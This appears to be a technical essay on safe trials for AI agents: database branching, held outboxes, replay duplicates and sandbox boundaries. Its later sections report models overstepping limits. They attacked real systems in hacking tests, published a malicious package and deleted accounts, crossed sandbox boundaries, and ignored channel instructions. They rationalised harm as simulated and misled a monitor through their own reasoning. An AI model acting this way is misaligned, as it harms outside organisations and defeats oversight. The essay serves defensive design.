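In Xata and Tiger Data, copies of a database share blocks of storage underneath PostgreSQL. Neon keeps a log of every change, marks the point in the log where a branch begins, and rebuilds data from the log when a query needs it. Dolt stores tables in a tree, much as Git stores files, so a new branch is just a new pointer to the top of the tree.

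Branches can be small and quick to create. The company fn2 gives each trial version of its software a PostgreSQL database in about 300 milliseconds, and nine of these databases took up 454 megabytes of disk in total. fn2 makes the copies from a snapshot of a database it had shut down cleanly, which avoids the problem of the duplicated $100.

A database and the program that uses it may need to be branched together, just as a file snapshot may need a matching copy of a program's memory. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the harness branches only the program, both versions write to the same database.

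### What BranchBench measured

An agent needs only one branch to test a single change but may need hundreds to compare many plans. Rolling back a transaction isn't enough for such comparisons, because the agent must discard one attempt before starting another. Ang, Durand and colleagues built BranchBench to test whether existing systems could handle such workloads.

In each step, a script creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch. The benchmark has five workloads, each with a two-hour limit. The table shows the number of steps completed by Neon and Dolt, the two most capable systems.

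| Workload | What it imitates | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Agents add features, change tables and run tests | 100 | 25 | All |
| Failure reproduction | An agent replays old transactions to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Agents try different repairs to faulty data | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Agents explore long sequences of choices, such as which warehouse fills each order | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
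| Simulation | Agents play out 1,000 random futures | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

None of the systems completed all five. Neon's service allowed only 20 active branches at once, because it gives each branch its own computing power. It also took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt branched almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. In the simulation, Dolt became so slow that the researchers couldn't collect its final figures.

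Tiger Data completed only failure reproduction, because it created branches slowly and limited the number of requests. Xata completed nothing, and the company disabled the researchers' access during the experiments. PostgreSQL's cloning and its ordinary transactions each completed failure reproduction and the simulation, both of which discard every branch after evaluating it.

Some of these failures reflect the limits of a commercial service more than the design of a database. Ang and colleagues used Neon, Xata and Tiger Data over a network, but ran Dolt and PostgreSQL on a server they controlled. For an agent testing one change, the most relevant test is probably failure reproduction, which needed only ten branches. Every system except Xata completed it. The benchmark doesn't show how branching affects a busy production database, because nobody else was using the data.

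### How agents explore a database

Agents seem to branch databases much more than people do. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. They don't explain how they counted, and the ratios don't show how many branches an agent needs at once.

Agents also run many queries to find out what a database contains. Liu and colleagues recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to combine data from two databases. The average run had 12.67 queries, of which only 1.26 attempted the full answer. Most of the others examined tables and columns or tried part of the answer. When the researchers gave the agent information such as which column held the relevant data, the average fell to 10.38 queries.

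In another experiment, models made 50 separate attempts at each question. Often fewer than 10% to 20% of the operations in the resulting queries were distinct, so a database could save work by reusing results. Success rates rose by 14% to 70% as the models made more attempts. But on a production database these queries would compete with customers' requests, so a branch with its own computing power can be useful even to an agent that only reads.

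### Replaying a change on the live database

After a successful trial, the agent still has to change the live database. It can repeat the operation there or bring over data from the branch.

Programmers usually repeat the operation by saving it as a migration, a script that changes a database's tables or their contents. The migration works on the rows that exist when it runs, so it keeps customers' recent changes, but the trial tested it on older rows.

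A migration that forbids two subscribers from having the same address could work on a branch at 9:00 and fail on the live database at 10:00 because somebody signed up twice at 9:40. PostgreSQL rejects the new rule and leaves the rows alone, so this failure does little harm. A migration that succeeds but deletes rows nobody reviewed is worse. The newsletter script could do this if a website fault marked more people as unsubscribed after the trial.

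A trial on a new branch just before the real run reduces this risk. Replit offers something similar when a user publishes an app. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of the production database, and waits for approval before changing the real one.

Replit carries over changes in table structure to production, but not the development data. When an agent renames a column, the change may look like one deleted column and one new one, so Replit asks the user to confirm the rename. Without that confirmation, it drops the column's data. Replit also doesn't carry over functions or triggers, which are pieces of code stored in the database, so an app that relies on them may work in development and fail in production.

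### Bringing back the branch's data

Sometimes an agent's changes don't follow a simple rule that can be repeated. If the agent has read 600 customer records and corrected each one individually, the useful result is the corrected data.

The simplest way to move a branch's changes into production is to replace production with the branch, but this discards any data added to production since the branch was created. Longoria (2025), in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, recommends this for some of Neon's customers because Neon doesn't merge branches. Neon keeps the old version as a backup, but somebody has to find the missing rows and add them again. Longoria therefore advises customers who can't lose such data to stop changes to production or reconcile the two versions afterwards.

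Dolt can merge the two versions instead. It compares each cell, meaning one column of one row, with its value when the branch began. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, a page by Dolt's makers, there is a conflict if both sides have changed the same cell to different values. For three cells in a customer table, this gives:

| Cell | Original value | Agent's branch | Live database | Merged value |
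|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 17, city | Pariss | Paris | Pariss | Paris |
| Customer 17, phone | 0141 | 0141 | 0187 | 0187 |
| Customer 42, city | Lodnon | London | Leeds | Conflict |

The merge keeps both changes to customer 17. For customer 42, the agent corrected a spelling mistake while the customer moved to another city, so somebody has to choose between the two changes. DoltHub explains that, by default, Dolt won't commit a merge with unresolved conflicts. Dolt can also list the conflicts before changing anything, according to DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025).

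A merge can break the database's rules even when no cells conflict. If the agent deletes a customer on the branch while that customer places an order on the live site, the merged database contains an order whose customer no longer exists. If the database requires every order to belong to an existing customer, Dolt detects the problem and blocks the merge commit until someone fixes it.

Dolt's rule doesn't catch every contradiction. Suppose a shop has ten lamps. The agent reserves one on its branch, and a customer buys one on the live site. Both versions now list nine lamps, so there is no conflict and the merged figure is nine, although only eight are available. Replaying the agent's operation, "subtract one", on the live database would give the right answer. Replay is therefore safer for counts and balances, while merging suits individual corrections to text.

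With several agents, the branches may also have to agree with one another. Liu and colleagues consider this an unsolved research problem.

### Private data in copies

A branch of production stops an agent from damaging the original, but the agent can still read every customer's record. Replit's separation has the same limitation, because for most apps its agent can read production data through a read-only copy. Whatever an agent reads usually goes to the company that runs the model, and an agent with internet access could also send it elsewhere.

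A branch can also preserve data that a company meant to erase. If the company deletes a customer's record on request, the live database gets a new block without it, but the old block remains for as long as a branch uses it. Neon lets users set an expiry date for branches, which limits how long the old data is kept.

Many teams mask the data, replacing real names and addresses with invented ones, or copy only a sample. Either method can hide the fault the trial was meant to find. Suppose 50 addresses in a subscriber table each appear twice, so a migration that forbids duplicates would fail. If the masking program gives every row a different invented address, the duplicates disappear and the migration passes. A random 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both copies of a particular address, and about a 0.5% chance of containing both copies of at least one of the 50.

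Consistent masking is better because it always replaces the same real address with the same invented one, which preserves duplicates and the links between customers and their orders. It protects privacy less well, since somebody might recognise a customer from an unusual series of orders. Masking can still hide faults that depend on the original text, such as an address too long for a new column. Somebody also has to update the masking rules whenever a table gains a column.

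For migrations, it may be better to keep the full data but hide it from the agent. The agent writes the migration using invented data. The harness then runs it on a full branch and reports only whether it worked, how long it took and how many rows it changed. The harness also has to filter error messages, because PostgreSQL's message about a duplicate includes the duplicated value. This leaves the agent with less information for fixing a failed migration, so a person with access to the data may have to help.

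If the agent needs to query real data, the database can restrict what the results reveal. Ang, Huang and colleagues built a system that adds rules to each query, such as allowing totals but not individual receipts. The rules added almost no time to standard test queries on five database systems. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether 13 queries broke a simple rule. The models took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per check and scored 0.4 on a scale where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms.

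Even when a rule is perfectly enforced, an agent can work out protected data by combining several answers. If a department's travel costs are $12,400 in total and $11,900 without one employee, that employee spent $500. Each query returns only a total, so a rule applied to each query separately allows both. To prevent this, the system would have to track what the agent had already learned, including anything it had saved in a file or passed to another program.

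## Messages that are prepared but not sent

A snapshot can restore a database after an agent changes the wrong rows, but it can't bring back an email, a post or a payment that has already reached somebody else. A trial therefore has to stop before the agent sends anything. The earlier trials of the newsletter script did this by blocking the mailing step, which protected the subscribers but left that step untested.

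### The output commit problem

Researchers encountered this problem decades ago, while designing systems that could recover from crashes. Such a system periodically saves its state, and after a crash it resumes from a saved state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that the system can't roll back the outside world. A printer can't remove a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. So before sending any output, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. The survey calls this the output commit problem and credits it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

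Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and the bank's computer crashes before saving the new balance. After the restart, the account still includes the $100 the customer withdrew. The bank can prevent this by saving the new balance before the machine pays out.

Holding messages back is harder when several programs depend on one another. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent on Strom and Yemini's method, attaches to each message a list of the earlier messages it depends on. In one example, a program has output ready for a printer, but the output depends on a message that another program has received but not yet saved. The system holds the output until that message is in permanent storage, while the programs keep working. It can send output early only if the receiver can wait for a final signal to commit or abort, as some databases can.

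An agent's harness needs a different test for releasing a message. The patented system only has to check that the earlier messages are safely stored, which it can do by comparing two lists of numbers. That comparison can't show whether an email has the right recipients and content. A system that solves the output commit problem perfectly will still send a wrong email, so somebody or something also has to check the message before it is sent.

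### Five ways to preview a message

| Preview | What happens to the message | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | The program prints it | Layout, attachments and the service's own checks |
| Saved draft | The mail service stores it in the sender's account | Delivery |
| Test recipient | The service sends it to an address the tester controls | The real recipient list |
| Provider's test mode | The provider processes it with invented data | Anything that depends on real accounts |
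| Outbox | It waits, complete, with its real recipients | Delivery |

Printing a message instead of sending it is the easiest preview to add, but the program may assemble the printed version differently from the real one. A draft is closer to the real message, and a person can open it in their usual mail program. Reviewing drafts this way works well for one email but badly for 3,800. The agent may also be able to send the draft itself. In Gmail, for example, the permission that lets a program write drafts also lets it send them.

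Using a test recipient is the only one of the five methods that delivers a message, so it can reveal a broken link or a message that lands in the spam folder. It can't reveal the newsletter script's reversed condition, because the tester's address has replaced the list that the condition produces. The program also has to replace every recipient's address. If it changes the "To" address but leaves a customer in the "Cc" line, that customer will receive the test email.

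Many payment companies offer a test mode. They issue a separate test key, and requests made with it move no money. A programmer can use it to check how the software handles a declined card, but not whether a particular customer's card will work or whether the amount is right for that customer. The protection works only if the agent uses the test key. An agent that finds the live key in a file, as the agent in the PocketOS case found a token, can make real payments during what was meant to be a test.

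A shop can ask the bank to authorise a card payment, which reserves the money, and then either collect the money or release it. An agent can use this step to check whether a card works before anyone approves the charge. Ordinary email has no equivalent, so the sender has to hold the message until someone approves it.

### The newsletter in an outbox

The repaired newsletter script removes the right 200 addresses. But suppose that during the repairs the agent moved the mailing code into a new function and forgot to delete the old lines. The script will now email everyone twice. The dry run didn't reveal this because it printed the list of recipients once, and the list was correct.

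For the next trial, the harness connects the script to an outbox instead of blocking its mail. The script runs to the end, and the outbox holds 7,600 messages for 3,800 addresses. The total is twice what it should be, and sorting by recipient shows two identical messages for each person, so nobody has to read them all. The harness could also check that no address gets the same issue twice. The user cancels the messages, the agent deletes the old lines, and the next run produces 3,800 messages. The user could instead have released one message from each pair, which would have worked this month but left the fault in the script for the next issue.

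If the subscriber list is in a database, the outbox can be a table in the same database. The script deletes the 200 addresses and adds the 3,800 messages in one transaction, and a separate program sends the messages after the transaction commits. If the script fails halfway, the database discards both the deletions and the messages. Programmers call this a transactional outbox.

### GitHub's staged mode

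In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of Agentic Workflows, in which users describe a job, such as sorting new bug reports, in ordinary language and a coding agent does it automatically (GitHub, 2026). According to *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026), GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to change things it shouldn't, and one of the four design principles is to "stage and vet all writes".

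According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, users can preview a workflow by adding the setting `staged: true`. The agent still does the whole job, but GitHub lists the writes it would have made instead of making them. For a new issue (a bug report or task), the preview shows the title, text, labels and assigned people. Users can also stage only one kind of output, for example by previewing proposed code changes while the agent still posts comments.

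Some of these previews show more than others. The user sees the full diff of a proposed code change, but only the name and size of an uploaded file, so the preview wouldn't show a password inside the file. If the agent wants to start another workflow, the preview lists the inputs but not what that workflow would do with them. Jobs that users write themselves, such as one that posts to the chat service Slack, have to check for staged mode in their own code. Without that check, the job would post its message during the preview.

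GitHub recommends running a workflow in staged mode on real events, adjusting the instructions until the output looks right, and then turning staged mode off. The next run produces new text that nobody has reviewed. Staged mode therefore tests whether a workflow tends to produce good messages, but it can't guarantee any particular one. After 20 good previews in a row, a workflow could still have a fault in about one run in seven, at the 95% confidence level. That fault rate may be acceptable for labels, which anyone can change back, but not for an announcement to customers.

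In July 2026, GitHub added a way to hold individual changes to an issue for a person's approval when an agent has low confidence in them. At launch this covered closing an issue and changing labels, assignees and a few other fields, but not comments. It doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident in. GitHub (2026) warns that approvals are a convenience and not a security control, because an agent with permission to change issues can make a change directly instead of suggesting it. Likewise, an outbox can reliably hold back an agent's emails only if the agent has no other way to send them, so only the program that releases the messages should have the mail password.

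### How Atomix books a trip

An agent's task often mixes messages with actions that it can undo. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that treats such a mixture as one transaction. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies which records the tool uses, how reversible its effects are and how to undo them. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation:

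1. The agent requests the reservations. Their adapters class them as reversible, so Atomix makes them at once and returns the companies' real confirmations.
2. The agent asks to send the email. Its adapter classes it as irreversible, so Atomix holds the request and replies that the email is queued.
3. When every call has returned, the harness seals the transaction, and the agent can't add anything more to it.
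4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish and checks that nothing the agent read has changed since. Users can add a check of their own at this point.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight has failed, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

Atomix could have held back the reservations too, but then the agent wouldn't have had the real times and prices to put in the email, and another customer might have taken the seat. If the agent reserves at once and later cancels, however, there may be a fee, and the airline may have turned somebody away in the meantime.

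The researchers tested whether emails were still sent when a task was aborted. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for aborting, including a failed tool, a timeout and outdated information. In another 500 trials, the email was supposed to be sent, and every method delivered all 500.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
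| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In one test, Atomix sent no emails before the commit, which was almost inevitable because it holds them until then. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers had written code to make them hold emails. This took about 50 lines per tool for one method and 30 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix, so the advantage of Atomix in this test is convenience.

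The result depends on the adapter classifying the email correctly. A programmer who, like Zhai and colleagues, considered a mistaken email compensable would have Atomix send each email immediately.

Even when a message has the right class, Atomix releases it once the transaction is complete, regardless of what it says. In a separate test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that had errors it doesn't check for. With an added check for those errors, it committed none. Atomix would send the doubled newsletter unless the user added a check that counted the messages. A person's approval can be added at the same point.

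Atomix also can't guarantee that a group of messages is sent all-or-nothing. It releases them one after another, so if the mail service fails after 1,500 of the 3,800 newsletters, 1,500 people have already received theirs. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out. Without that record, someone would probably run the whole script again and send the first 1,500 people a second copy.

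### Cordon's outbox

*Cordon* also holds outgoing actions until the end of a task, but its outbox stores more about each one. An entry includes the recipient, the content, the information the content came from, the permission it needs, a key for recognising duplicates, and whether Cordon has released it.

Tracking where information came from helps catch leaks that are hard to see in the message itself. Suppose an agent investigating a failure reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for its team. A filter that searches for the key will miss it if the agent has encoded it or split it in two. Cordon records that the message derives from a file containing a secret, and can block the message for that reason. The drawback is that this can also block harmless summaries, which are probably the majority.

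In Cordon, an approval applies to one action, one recipient and a limited time. Permission to email one customer doesn't cover emailing another, and the time limit reduces the risk that a message goes out after its contents are outdated. In tests, Cordon stopped the harmful step in all 45 risky workflows the researchers constructed. Those workflows included file changes and deletions as well as messages, so the result doesn't measure how well the outbox works.

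The hardest case for any outbox is a crash just after it hands a message to the mail service but before it records having done so. After the restart, the outbox has no record of whether the message went out. Resending it may produce a duplicate, and not resending it may mean that the recipient gets nothing. Cordon resends only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the message for later review. This is the right choice for a payment but the wrong one for a fire alarm, because a duplicate warning is much better than no warning.

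### What an agent does with a "queued" reply

When an agent sends a real email, it gets a reply from the mail service, perhaps with a message number or an error. If the email is held in an outbox instead, the agent gets only a notice that the email is waiting and has to continue without that reply.

Holding a message for review causes a problem when a later step needs something from the reply. Often the email is the last step, so this doesn't matter. But if an agent pays a supplier and then emails the payment's reference number to the accountant, the email can't include the number while the payment is held. The harness can release the payment first and let the agent write the email afterwards, but this requires two reviews. Alternatively, the agent can leave a marked gap for the outbox to fill in when the number arrives, so the reviewer approves everything except the number.

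An outbox that holds messages until the whole task is finished suits announcements and confirmations much better than correspondence. Suppose an agent emails a hotel to ask about a group discount and needs the answer before it can book. If the question and the booking are in the same transaction, the task can never finish, because the email won't be sent until the agent is done and the agent needs the hotel's answer first. The question has to be sent separately, with its own approval.

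The agent could also easily tell the user "I've sent the confirmation" when the message is still waiting for review, because a successful call to an email tool usually means that the email has gone. If a reviewer then cancels the message, the user will wrongly think that the traveller has the details. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't measure how often agents make this mistake, but it seems likely enough to guard against, given how many of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

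*Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes an older version of the solution, in which a device that sends the system a message gets two acknowledgements. The first means that the message has arrived and the device can send the next one. The second means that the system has taken responsibility for the message, so the device no longer has to keep it in case of a crash.

A harness can do the same for an agent. The first reply should be explicit, for example "Waiting for approval. Not sent." The second should come when the outbox has sent or cancelled the message. Atomix reports at the end whether the transaction committed. If the agent finishes before the second reply, the harness can add each message's status to the agent's final report, taking it from the outbox rather than the agent's memory.

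### Why a repeated run is not the same run

A harness that restores an agent to an earlier state is usually designed on the assumption that the agent will repeat its actions. Traditional recovery methods rely on the same assumption. Elnozahy and colleagues describe systems that record every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, and replay them after a crash. The program then repeats exactly the same steps, so the system can detect and discard any output it has already sent.

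With payment services, a program attaches a unique reference number to each payment and sends the same number if it has to retry. The bank sees that it has already handled that number and doesn't pay again. This prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the original number.

A language model that repeats a payment after being restored to an earlier state may well write a different reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, make payments through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. When they restored the agent to a point before the payment, it paid again in all 10 trials, each time with a new number that the bank accepted. Without a restore, there were no duplicate payments in 10 trials. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output doesn't reliably keep the number the same, because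 small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

Ten trials with one model can't establish how common the problem is, but the mechanism needs little further evidence. Reference numbers are meant to be unique, so a model that makes one up twice will probably produce two different numbers. The simplest precaution is for the harness to create the number and store it where a restore doesn't affect it. The harness could base the number on the invoice, so that a second attempt to pay invoice 1,041 has the same reference as the first.

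Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy. A program between the agent and its tools would record every irreversible action and the response to it. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the program would return the old response without paying again. If the amount or the recipient had changed, it would block the request until somebody explicitly chose to start a new line of work. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes, for example by treating two genuine $500 payments to the same supplier as one.

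Duplicates can occur even without a language model's variability. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks for building agents, using simple programs in place of models so that every run was predictable. One of them, LangGraph, repeated a completed step after a crash even though it had saved the step's result. CrewAI did too, although its documentation says that a restored run doesn't repeat completed work. CrewAI's saved state looked as if the step had run once, and only a separate record of outside effects showed that it had run twice. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have been charged twice, and the saved state wouldn't have shown the second charge.

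Approvals can also take effect more than once. Khan had several copies of a program respond to the same approval in LangGraph at the same moment. With 16 copies, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials. A second response that arrived after the action had finished did no harm, so the danger lasts only until the action finishes. A user who clicks "approve" twice because the page is slow could cause a double payment if two servers handle the clicks. Khan's fix marks the approval as used in a shared database before the action starts. In tests of the fix with two copies, one ran the action and the other received an error.

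When Khan returned to an earlier approval and gave a different decision, LangGraph ignored the new decision and repeated the action using the old one. This happened in all 80 runs with real Claude models.

An outbox can itself cause duplicates if it is restored from a snapshot. Suppose the newsletter's outbox is a table in the subscriber database, and somebody takes a snapshot while the 3,800 messages are waiting. The messages go out, and the next day somebody has to restore the snapshot after an unrelated accident. The table again lists 3,800 waiting messages, and the sending program mails them all a second time. To prevent this, the sending program needs to check each message against a record of sent messages kept outside the database before mailing it.

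### Releasing the reviewed message

Running an agent twice on the same task can change an email's wording, recipients or amounts. If a user approves a preview and the harness then runs the agent again to send the email, the user hasn't approved the new version. The two versions will usually be similar, but the user reviews the email to catch occasional errors, and the second version could contain one that wasn't in the first.

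The harness should store the finished message, including its attachments and recipients, and send exactly that when the user approves it. It can compute a fingerprint of the stored message, a short code that changes if any part of the message does, and attach the approval to that fingerprint. The program that releases the message checks that its current fingerprint matches the approved one, then sends it without calling the model. If the agent edits the message after the review, the fingerprints no longer match and the message goes back to the reviewer. A staged GitHub workflow could work this way too, if GitHub saved the previewed issues and let the user post them unchanged.

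A stored message can go out of date while it waits. If a price has changed, the user should cancel the message and review a new one, since an automatic correction would send text that nobody had seen. Removing recipients automatically is safer. If five of 3,800 recipients unsubscribe after the user approves a newsletter, the release program can drop their five messages and send the other 3,795 unchanged.

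## Where sandboxes fail

Running a trial on a copy of a folder or database protects the original, but the trial can still affect other things. A sandbox's boundary extends to everything an action inside it can reach, including network connections, credentials, shared storage, quotas and people.

Suppose the organisation copies its whole newsletter project so that an agent can test its repairs safely. The copied settings still contain the key to the live mail service, and nobody blocks outgoing connections. When the agent runs the script, it deletes 200 addresses from the copied subscriber file, which does no harm, and then mails the newsletter to the remaining 3,800 real people. The mail service sends the emails because the key is valid and nothing in the request marks it as a test.

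Replacing the addresses with invented ones would protect the subscribers but not the organisation. If its mail plan allows 10,000 messages a month, three test runs would use up the allowance and leave none for the real mailing. Mail to invented addresses also bounces, and mail companies often treat a sender with many bounces as a spammer.

### A checklist for the copied newsletter

| Part of the boundary | What can go wrong in the copy | How to check |
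|---|---|---|
| Network | The script contacts the live mail service | Try to connect from inside the sandbox, without sending anything |
| Credentials | The settings hold the live key | Search the files, the environment variables and the Git history for it |
| Shared storage | A link leads to the real subscriber file | Write a marker file in each folder the script uses, then look for it in the original |
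| Quotas | Test messages count towards the monthly limit | Send one test message to the tester and see whether the live account's counter moves |
| People | Subscribers get mail, or a failed test wakes the engineer on duty | List everyone the script can contact, including for error alerts, and substitute the tester |

Starting with empty settings and adding test keys is safer than copying the real settings and removing the live keys. If somebody forgets a key, the test then fails instead of sending real email. Each check of the sandbox boundary should also be harmless if the boundary is open, so the network check only opens a connection.

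Either removing the key or blocking the network would have prevented the accident, so the team should do both. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 400. But the failures may well not be independent, because somebody who thinks "it's only the test folder" could skip both.

### Simulated targets and a real connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret hidden on a practice machine. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and identified Irregular as the outside company that ran the test environment. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a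 misconfiguration had left the connection open.

TechSpot reports that Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security" and that there had been a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume the other has checked the boundary. A named person therefore needs to run the checklist from inside the sandbox, and again when the settings change.

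Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth incident, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The models held different beliefs about the systems they had reached:

| Model | What it said about the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Time ran out |
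| An internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | The outside system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Each case caused real harm. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user records and deleted at least one account.

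### How the models explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the original session, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. So the model could recognise the evidence, but the earlier part of the session led it to interpret that evidence differently.

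The researchers also replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, roughly the same as before. Adding a line that said outright that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

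The internal research model was more careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it wasn't. It classified 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time classified 66% that way. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

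An agent can know that a system is real and still assume that a test gives it permission to attack. Opus 4.7 made this mistake. When the researchers paused its session and asked, it said in 89% of replies that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. A notice on the outside system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched that system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

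### Telling an agent that mistakes are cheap

An agent that thinks its mistakes have no consequences has less reason to avoid them. Teams can also take more risks once they have trials, but in an agent a sentence in the prompt can cause the problem. In a further experiment with the research model, Anthropic's researchers began its reasoning with a statement about its surroundings. The model stopped attacking in every replay when the statement described the surroundings as real, in 14% when it was neutral, and in none when it described them as simulated. All the replays started from a session in which an attack was already under way, so the figures don't apply to ordinary work, but they are good evidence that an agent's belief about whether its surroundings are real can affect what it does.

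Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume that it is in one when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the setting was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, but the same reasoning would be harmful in a real setting.

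A prompt that describes mistakes as low-stakes has to be accurate, and something other than the agent has to keep it accurate. A network block still works if the agent misreads its surroundings. Instructions are less dependable over a long session. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% if it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% if it had taken three.

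A second model that checks the agent can be misled by the same false premise. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor should therefore also judge the actions without the agent's reasoning, though this isn't always enough. The same monitor flagged nothing in the research model's session when it saw only the actions and their results.

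A good argument against having agents treat every trial as real is that a sandbox exists to let them do things they shouldn't do elsewhere. Testing a backup, for example, requires destroying a copy of the database and restoring it. An agent that refuses to delete anything, or asks for permission each time, learns nothing about the backup and wastes the money spent on the sandbox. Excessive caution also annoys users. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that some tasks were impossible and one without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable, but it now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

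A prompt can permit experimentation without making a claim about the whole environment. "You may delete anything in this folder, and the harness blocks email" is more useful than "this is a simulation" because the permission covers only the folder. If the agent finds a mail server that responds, nothing in the prompt implies that the server is fake. The agent also knows that the prompt was wrong about email being blocked, so it should stop and report the fault.

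The agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target, found that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried seven more times. Anthropic also replayed the research model's session, this time giving the model permission to end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

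### Sandboxes that block legitimate work

A sandbox can also be too restrictive. Agents often need access to files outside the project folder, because programs read the user's settings and installers write to shared folders. Zhong and colleagues collected cases where the sandbox blocked builds and tests, and the harness offered to rerun the failed command without it. After enough of these offers, users tended to switch the sandbox off.

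Of the six harnesses in the study, Codex and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default and offered this way around it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left users to turn it on, and OpenCode had no sandbox. Other protections have the same weakness. One Cursor user disabled protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

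A stricter sandbox can protect people less if more of them turn it off. Suppose a strict sandbox would stop 90% of harmful errors, but half of its users turn it off. It would then stop 45% of harmful errors overall. A looser sandbox that would stop 70%, but that only one user in 20 turns off, would stop 66.5% overall.

It would help if users could allow a small exception instead of turning off the sandbox, but common tools make this awkward. When a sandbox starts, Docker and Bubblewrap, two programs for isolating commands, fix which files a command can access, so a user has to recreate the sandbox to add a folder. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a running program tighten its own restrictions but never loosen them. The harness could first run the newsletter script on a tiny list and record which files and addresses it requests. The user could then allow the template folder, refuse the live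 mail service, and start the real trial with those settings.

Agents can look for a way around a closed sandbox too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which OpenAI's staff used on a limited scale. OpenAI wrote that earlier models would stop at a sandbox's limits and return to the user, but that this one "often kept trying" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*). It once posted on public GitHub repositories despite instructions to use only Slack. OpenAI paused access to the model, fixed the weaknesses and later resumed limited use.

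Anthropic tested this tendency on simulated programming and data tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models generally did better, but users can't assume an untested model will. A sandbox that makes an ordinary job impossible gives the agent a reason to probe the boundary, so the harness should let the agent report what it needs and wait.

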